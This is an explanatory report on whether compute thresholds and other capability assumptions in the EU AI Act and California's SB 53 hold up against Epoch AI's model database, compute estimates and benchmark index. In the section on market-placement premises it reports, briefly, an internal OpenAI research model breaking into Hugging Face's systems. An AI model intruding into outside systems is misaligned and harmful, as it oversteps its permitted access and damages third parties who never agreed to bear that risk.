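# Public datasets and scientific panels as evidence against the capability assumptions in AI rules

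## Capability assumptions in AI rules and what would count as evidence against them

Laws on artificial intelligence depend on capability premises, which are factual assumptions about what AI systems can do or how anyone can know it. For example, a legislature that wants to impose special duties on the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, and its choice of method depends on an assumption about what makes a model powerful. A capability premise can become outdated while the rule based on it stays in force.

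Several public sources might provide evidence against a rule's capability assumptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps datasets on AI models and the computing power behind them. Stanford University publishes a yearly statistical survey, the AI Index. Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, with shorter Key Updates between editions, and two scientific panels advise the United Nations and the European Union. These sources differ in what they collect and how quickly, so each may be useful against only some assumptions.

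### How a premise gets into a law

The clearest examples are rules based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These rules set a compute threshold, above which the law presumes a model to be highly capable or applies extra duties.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Establishing that directly would take technical tools and benchmarks, which the article does not specify. Its second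 paragraph instead presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption rests on an empirical assumption that training compute indicates capability.

A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it safe, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an article from the law firm WilmerHale. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal notice from the EU's scientific panel. It then weighs other criteria, such as dataset size, benchmark results and the model's market reach.

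California's Senate Bill 53 has no such exceptions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's text, which defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside the definition, even if it proves highly capable and dangerous.

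Legislators had reasons for choosing compute other than its accuracy as a measure of capability. The law firm Pinsent Masons, drawing on the Act's recitals, notes that training takes so much planning that a provider can know in advance that it will exceed the threshold. California's Legislature likewise asked that future definitions be simple, usable before training begins and open to checking by outsiders. A measure may meet all of these criteria and still be a poor proxy for capability, so evidence that compute is a poor proxy does not settle what should replace it.

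Both thresholds stand as of early December 2026. The EU amended the Act this year, but the Service Desk's text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no change to Article 51. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), but its future is less certain. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft federal bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

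### Four premises and their refutation

The four assumptions below are inferred from what must be true for the provisions to work as intended, because neither law lists its assumptions.

| | Premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training compute tracks capability. | Models well below the threshold regularly match models above it on tests of the capabilities the law is concerned with. |
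| 2 | A threshold catches only a few leading models. | The number of developers above the line passes a limit set in advance, or many models above it trail the frontier. |
| 3 | Tests before release reveal what a model can do. | After release, someone finds a dangerous capability in the unmodified model that the developer's tests had looked for and missed. |
| 4 | Risk to outsiders begins when a developer places a model on the market. | A model that its developer has not released causes harm outside the company. |

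The EU's compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, which is a claim about most models. Its drafters expected exceptions, so one small but highly capable model would not refute it, but it would be refuted if such models appeared regularly. A single such model would be stronger evidence against California's rule, because the definition there gives officials no discretion to add it.

The premise that a threshold catches only a few models is separate, and both premises can fail at the same time. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, argued that a threshold nobody could update might capture routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from "a handful of companies",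 and adds that this might change. In its findings for SB 53, California's Legislature referred to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require new legislation. Neither law says how many models count as "few", so anyone testing this premise has to choose a number beforehand. They also have to decide what to count, because SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The number of developers above 10^26 could rise considerably while the number subject to those duties stayed small.

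The premise about testing is the hardest to refute. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or at deployment, which helps only if assessments at that stage can find the capabilities that matter. To refute this, an observer needs both the test result from before release and evidence of a capability found later in the same model. If a user has since fine-tuned the model or connected it to new tools, the capability may come from the modification. If the developer never tested for the capability, the discovery shows a gap in the testing programme but not whether testing could have found it. The pre-release result is often not public, because the statute requires only summaries and developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

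An event in July 2026 refuted the premise about the market. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributed the intrusion primarily to an internal-only research model.

Commentators disagree about how far the EU AI Act depends on this premise. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. But the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings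 under which the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, along with the objections, the most complex of which is the exception for scientific research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

California relies only partly on the premise. Its public transparency reports are due at deployment, but large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

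### Assumption monitoring

Assumption monitoring means writing down the assumptions behind a rule and watching for evidence that one has failed. The practice comes from military planning. Around the end of the Cold War, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, were helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, but extrapolating trends no longer worked. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the existing plan instead. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes, then identify which ones a plausible event could break within the planning period. For each of these, they define "signposts", events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in the assumption's vulnerability. They also plan actions to influence whether the assumption holds and to hedge against its failure.

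One of their examples shows why planners should watch for more than the most likely failure. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran the continent, European governments asked the troops to leave, or American voters wanted them home. It failed because the threat disappeared, which few planners would have ranked as the most likely cause.

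Dewar and colleagues wanted a signpost to be both unambiguous and genuine, and found it harder to make one unambiguous. For example, they imagined a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not establish that this had happened, and they thought seven in a row would not either. Somebody has to judge which collection of instances is enough. In AI, it may be just as hard to ensure that a signpost is genuine, since many of the figures that bear on a rule's premise come from the developers it binds.

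Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, applied the method to industrial accidents. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson 2015), she credits RAND with the idea and defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or is dangerously weak. Her programme looks for assumptions that have become false and those that were false from the start. The assumptions behind a compute threshold could be false in either way. She requires that each indicator be traceable to an assumption, and writes that decades of work on general, industry-wide indicators produced little progress. By that standard, a chart of AI progress becomes an indicator only when somebody specifies which premise it bears on and what reading would count against it.

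Leveson also advises against ranking assumptions by how probable their failure seems. Boeing's engineers estimated that the 787 would have one lithium-ion battery failure per ten million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and all four premises above could.

### Coverage, lag and measurement validity

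An indicator is a quantity or observation that people track because a change in it would be evidence for or against a premise. Three properties determine how useful a source of indicators is.

Coverage is the share of the relevant models, developers or events that a source records. Which ones are relevant depends on the premise being tested. A database might list nine in ten of the models on sale but have no coverage for a premise about harm from unreleased models.

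Measurement validity is the degree to which a number measures what it is taken to measure. Leveson cites an investigation at BP's Grangemouth complex which suggested that companies had gained a false sense of safety by managing personal injury rates. Those rates revealed little about the risk of a major chemical accident. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models, and its validity is also in question when someone offers a school mathematics score as evidence about "high impact capabilities".

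Lag is the time between a change in the world and its publication in a source. It includes the time from event to disclosure, from disclosure to record, and from record to publication. After publication, the regulator adds its own delay before making a decision, and the rule stays wrong until then.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with a tenth of the compute set by the EU threshold, and the model performs as well as the best models above the threshold.

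| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Event to disclosure | The company publishes test scores and a compute figure | 45 |
| Disclosure to record | An analyst enters them in a database | 20 |
| Record to publication | A yearly report prints the database's figures | 150 |
| Publication to decision | The regulator studies the report and changes the threshold | 240 |
| Total | | 455 |

The yearly report has a lag of 215 days. A regulator who read the database directly would learn of the model on day 65 and could act by day 305, assuming that new entries go online at once. The database's staff cannot shorten the first 45 days, which are spent waiting for the company to publish. If the company never publishes, that wait never ends, and the problem is coverage rather than delay.

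Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the office publishes an anonymised summary only once a year, starting on 1 January 2027. An incident reported later that month may not appear in a summary until 2028.

Different institutions handle the last step in the EU and California. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, the first by 1 January 2027.

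### When silence is evidence

In most months, a source reports nothing against a premise. How strongly this supports the premise depends on how likely the source would have been to detect a failure.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a premise has already failed. Call this chance p, and let d be the probability that a given source would have reported the failure by now. If the source never raises false alarms and has reported no failure, the chance that the premise has failed is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The official's estimate then falls from 30% to about 4% if the source detects nine failures in ten, but only to about 28% if it detects one in ten. Poor coverage lowers d. So does a long lag, because data that closed last year cannot include a failure from last month, and so does using a measure that would not change when the capability did.

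The Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents ever, had a high-temperature alarm on its chemical tanks. Leveson recounts that when managers shut off the refrigeration, the plant also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so a silent alarm no longer showed that the tanks were at a safe temperature. Collecting more metrics does not by itself solve this problem. NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped anyone predict the loss.

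## Estimates of training compute in Epoch AI's model database

To test whether training compute tracks capability (premise 1) or whether a threshold covers only a few leading models (premise 2), researchers need to know how much compute was used to train particular models. Developers often don't disclose this. Epoch AI maintains the largest public database of AI models, and its staff estimate many of the missing figures. The strength of these estimates as evidence against a premise depends on how the staff make them and on which models are missing from the database.

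### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, gives three conditions for entry. Reliable documentation of the model must exist, some component of it must learn, and somebody must actually have trained it. Staff then mark a model as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- more than one million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
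- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance, or similar importance in the judgement of the staff

Epoch AI's definitions differ between pages. Its FAQ still gives the citation criterion as 1,000 citations. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute at its release, while the guide to the database's fields uses the top five. Anyone plotting "notable" or "frontier" models over time should check whether a change in the trend comes from a change in the definition.

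When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI gives preference to the version that used the most compute, and adds others if they are notable in their own right. This rule makes the database slightly less likely to include counterexamples to premise 1, because the small, efficient versions are the most likely to show that compute is a poor guide to capability.

Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated web search and through staff who follow the news, the main laboratories and benchmark results. It says it adds the most prominent models within days of release, but others can take up to months. The downloadable file is updated daily, which adds little further delay.

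The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. According to Epoch AI, it held 3,731 by late November, and 1,429 of those (38%) had a figure for training compute. Many of the rest are too small to matter for a legal threshold, since only 521 models in the database may have used more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. It may be worse for Chinese models, which Epoch AI's data team finds harder to discover, although the team thinks the problem is limited near the frontier.

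### Three ways to estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a compute figure, staff enter it. Otherwise, Epoch AI's *Estimation* recommends counting operations where the details allow it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. For a whole training run this gives:

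training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives both inputs. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, but they are divided into separate "experts", and the model uses only a few experts for each token. The formula needs the number of active parameters, which is 32.6 billion. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

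6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Kimi K2's estimated training compute is less than a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using total instead of active parameters would give 9.7 × 10^25, almost ten times the threshold. Small differences in the inputs can also determine whether a model exceeds it. K2's successor has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If the company had trained it on the same number of tokens as K2, the formula would give 9.7 × 10^24, and another 0.6 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

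The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days to train on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

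Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, but only about 2% of records contain a figure, so analysts usually have to assume one. The assumption introduces little error when a model is well documented. Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B for Epoch AI to use both methods, which gave 7.7 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute is harder to estimate for closed models. When estimating OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI had to allow for one training run having lasted anywhere from 90 to 165 days, which alone changes the estimate for that run by a factor of 1.8.

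When a developer discloses neither a model's architecture nor its hardware, analysts can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute. They then find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the model's score, and take the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and inferring it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

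Such errors can put a model on the wrong side of a legal compute threshold. Training Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the inferred figure was 1.5 × 10^25. For a Llama 3 model, the actual figure was 6.3 × 10^24 and the inferred one was 2.0 × 10^25. Many of today's leading models are reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. Epoch's analysts do not apply the method to these models because the relationship between training compute and scores may be different for them.

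### What the error bands mean for a threshold

Each record has a confidence label. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. The table applies these intervals to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

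| Label | Estimate that places a model above 10^25 | Estimate that places a model below 10^25 | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | over 3 × 10^25 | under 3.3 × 10^24 | 85% |
| Likely | over 10^26 | under 10^24 | 69% |
| Speculative | over 3.1 × 10^26 | under 3.2 × 10^23 | 63% |

The last column assumes that errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. Even with the best label, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 does not settle whether a model is above the threshold, because the interval runs from 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. The 85% chance that such a model is above it may justify a regulator in asking the developer for its records, but would be weak grounds for imposing duties. Kimi K2's interval falls just below the threshold. Its developer published the inputs to the estimate, which earns a Confident label under Epoch's rules, so the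 interval's upper end is three times the estimate, or 9.1 × 10^24.

The labels can overstate the uncertainty of an estimate because each one describes the least certain of three values in the record (compute, parameters and dataset size). A figure that the developer published may be accurate to well within a factor of 3.

California's threshold is 10^26, so every estimate in the table has to be ten times higher to place a model above it. A Likely record would need to exceed 10^27. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, so only a Confident record can establish that a known model is above California's threshold.

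### The circularity in inferred figures

Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores cannot be used to test premise 1, however many there are, because the inference assumes the premise. Suppose a developer discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute and keeps it secret. It trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model scores as well as a typical model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who infers the model's compute from those scores will record 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On a chart of capability against compute, the model will fall on the curve and seem to support the premise, although it is a counterexample.

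Epoch AI tells users to exclude such entries from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, and provides a field for filtering them out. In an analysis of Chinese models that used data from January 2025, it inferred the compute of eleven models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the figures out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most.

The filter may not remove the whole problem. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes some whose compute was not estimated with a fitted curve, but with sensible guesses that were still based partly on performance. GPT-4.1 is on the list because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. The video generator Sora is there because its output was better than that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing resources.

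*Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot's model scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, against 54.6% for GPT-4.1. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 75.1% and 66.3%. Kimi K2, which is below the EU threshold, seems to have beaten GPT-4.1, which is above it. This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks, because GPT-4.1 was placed above the threshold partly on the basis of its performance.

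Llama 3.1 405B would be a clearer comparison with Kimi K2. Meta published its parameter and token counts, from which Epoch calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With a Confident label, that estimate is high enough to place the model above the threshold, while Kimi K2's is low enough to place it below. Premise 1 depends on pairs like this, which closed models rarely provide.

### Counts of models above the thresholds

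By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from twelve developers, including Aramco, Huawei and NVIDIA as well as the best-known laboratories. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below that threshold but could not rule out that they had reached it. Twelve developers is more than the handful that the European Commission described in 2024. If an official had set a limit of ten developers for premise 2, the count would have passed it by mid-2025.

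Nine entries on the list are labelled "high-precision", fourteen "low-precision" and ten "speculative". If these labels correspond to Confident, Likely and Speculative, only Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 have estimates high enough to place them individually above 10^25. Behemoth's figure was preliminary because Meta was still training the model. However, this standard is too strict for a count, because the errors partly cancel if some models on the list are really below the line and some of the 22 are above it.

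Errors in the estimates cancel out less if they tend to go in the same direction. Newer models usually get more capability from the same compute, so estimating a newer model's compute from older models' scores overstates it. Epoch's analysts gave this as a reason for not inferring a compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

The search was more likely to find successful models. The analysts reviewed all recent releases from the largest developers, but they looked for large models from lesser-known laboratories mainly among high scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards. They could have missed a mediocre model that one of these laboratories trained with 10^25 FLOP. Such a model would be evidence against both premises, because it would be above the threshold but behind the frontier and less capable than its compute suggests.

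The count is also much older than the current version of the database. It includes no models released after mid-2025 and omits Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Users can download the current file and recount, but filtering by compute would miss models without a numerical estimate, including eight of the 33 on the list.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and the number of models, and projected about 10 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios gave 61 and 528 for 2030. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the dataset to pass the threshold. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

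The forecast for the start of 2027 can soon be checked, but a count below the forecast would be hard to interpret. The forecast covers only models with compute estimates, and in 2023 only 44 of 70 notable base models had one. If developers disclose less, the database will show fewer models above the compute threshold even if the true number rises as expected.

Hardware is unlikely to limit the number of models above the thresholds. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs one site could complete each month, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The largest known run used 50 times the threshold. This evidence counts strongly against premise 2 in the EU. In California, the count is too small and uncertain to show much either way, and most of the law's duties also depend on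 revenue, which the model database does not track.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each new GPT model used to take more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

The explanation lies in how OpenAI divided compute between two stages of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training refines it for particular kinds of tasks. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get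 the same performance. In the article's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the performance that had taken $200 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it had limited data and the effect varies between benchmarks.

They think OpenAI chose a smaller model because applying the new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, experiments and data than the company had. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially in coding. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

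This is evidence against a strict version of premise 1, in which more training compute always means a more capable model. It does not refute the premise as the EU's threshold uses it, because the article does not place GPT-5 below 10^25 FLOP. The tenfold reduction in compute could weaken the premise more than the comparison between the two models does. If it holds generally, a developer could use 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP with the older techniques.

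More gradual improvements in algorithms have a similar effect. Epoch AI cites estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used for Kimi K2, in roughly nine months to two years.

The evidence against California's threshold of 10^26 looks stronger. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 is 6.3 × 10^25, so most of the best models of that period were probably below the threshold. One of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its estimate is based on Anthropic's comments about cost, so the circularity does not affect it. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, and the upper end equals the threshold. Some of the models with the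 most compute, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best rival models.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is an estimate, because OpenAI published neither compute figure. The authors expected the reversal to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. They also counted only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and they thought GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. If so, the more capable model would also be the one that used more compute.

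The case also illustrates the circularity. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from its benchmark scores. The article puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million for some 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that price, the $200 million in the GPT-4.5 illustration would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the inferred figure. Both costs are rough, and prices differ between runs. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its compute, because inference from scores would then underestimate how much OpenAI had used.

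### What the records miss

**Unreleased models.** The database can include disclosed models that the public cannot use, but Epoch AI notes that it omits models nobody has revealed. This makes it nearly useless as evidence about premise 4, that risk to outsiders begins when a developer places a model on the market. The internal research model to which OpenAI mainly attributed the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion is the kind that could do harm before it had an entry. Even released models are published some time after training ends, and the lag of days or months that Epoch reports does not include that delay.

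The largest known run may be an example of the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That trend would imply a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by fourteen months after Grok 4's release, yet Grok 4 was still the largest known run at that point. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped revealing their largest runs, and the database alone is not enough to tell which.

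Developers of frontier models have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years, so analysts have to rely more on their weaker methods. Outsiders also have to take many of the published figures on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the existing compute-based rules it examined had an independent technical way to verify reported figures or confirm that developers had disclosed all relevant runs. Anyone can count the parameters in the published files of an open-weight model like Kimi K2, but the number of training tokens is much harder to check.

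California's definition counts the compute used after pre-training for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from feedback on its attempts. Only 7% of the records have a figure for fine-tuning. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the database, also has a column for post-training compute. The calculation for Kimi K2 covers only pre-training, although Moonshot also used reinforcement learning.

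Leaving post-training out of compute estimates made little difference when it used 1% of the compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would match pre-training in eight months, and an estimate based on pre-training alone would be half the true total. The authors doubted such growth could last much more than a year. Epoch's model counts also treat a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one model. This avoids double counting compute but could hide a version that is much more capable than its base.

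Distillation trains a model on synthetic data generated by a stronger model. The formula counts the compute the new model uses to learn from this text, but not the compute the stronger model used to generate it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter of the stronger model, and learning from it takes 6 per active parameter of the new model. If the stronger model has three times as many active parameters, generating the text takes as much compute as learning from it, even before including the compute used to train the stronger model.

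An experiment in *Kimi K2* shows that this can affect capability. The developers trained an early version of the model either on the same texts ten times or on ten versions rephrased by a language model, once each. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, was 23.8% with repetition and 28.9% with rephrasing. The formula would give similar training compute for both, assuming the rephrased texts were about as long as the originals.

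Synthetic text is now common in training data. Pre-training for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a group of six open models, used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. A company can also generate training data with another company's model. Fortune (2026) reported that the American firm Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Epoch AI asks, but does not settle, whether a small model's compute total should include the compute used to train the larger model that produced its data.

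**Compute used at run time.** A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore this kind of compute, and suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at run time. These figures are illustrative, and the actual trade-off would depend on the task. Epoch's model records have no field for run-time compute. If a developer improves a released model's answers by letting it reason for longer, its recorded training compute stays the same.

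## Benchmark scores and Epoch AI's combined capability index

To test premise 1, researchers need a measure of capability to compare with estimates of training compute, and most use benchmark scores. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculates the index without compute data, so comparing a model's index value with its training compute is not circular unless someone inferred the compute figure from benchmark scores.

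### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have an index value. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, with consistent, documented settings across models. It takes scores on another 32 from outside leaderboards, whose testers may have used different settings for different models. For the other 14, mostly older tests, it relies on scores that developers reported for their own models.

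Developers can choose to publish only flattering results. Epoch AI accepts that this could bias the index, but says its own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce the problem because both include results regardless of the outcome.

Epoch adjusts the scores before combining them. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch counts 25% as zero, and a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. It makes a similar correction at the top of the scale when a known share of the questions is faulty. If a model has several scores on one benchmark because testers tried different settings, Epoch keeps the highest.

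### One scale for many tests

The mathematics comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes with capability around that point. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

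| | Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model B | 150 | 59% | 72% |

Model B's capability is 4.6 points above the difficulty of ARC-AGI. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.97, and the formula turns this into 72%.

The formula also works in reverse:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose model A was tested only on WeirdML and scored 39%, while model B was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Their estimated capabilities would be 139.8 and 149.9, which puts model B about ten points ahead even though the two models were not tested on the same benchmark.

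Epoch doesn't know any of these quantities in advance, so it estimates them all together, using models tested on several benchmarks to determine how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that this is false but finds that the assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, and Gemini models did the reverse.

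Epoch also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics. It scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The overall score could mislead a regulator concerned about one capability.

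### Why single benchmarks expire

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to distinguish them. FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, is a recent example. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, solved 38%. In September, 14 months after the launch of Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as Latent Space reported.

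The formula shows why scores near 100% carry little information about capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 points of capability, while a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to 2 points. One faulty question or lucky answer near the top can therefore shift the estimate ten times as much as it would near 50%. At a score of 100%, the formula sets no upper limit on capability.

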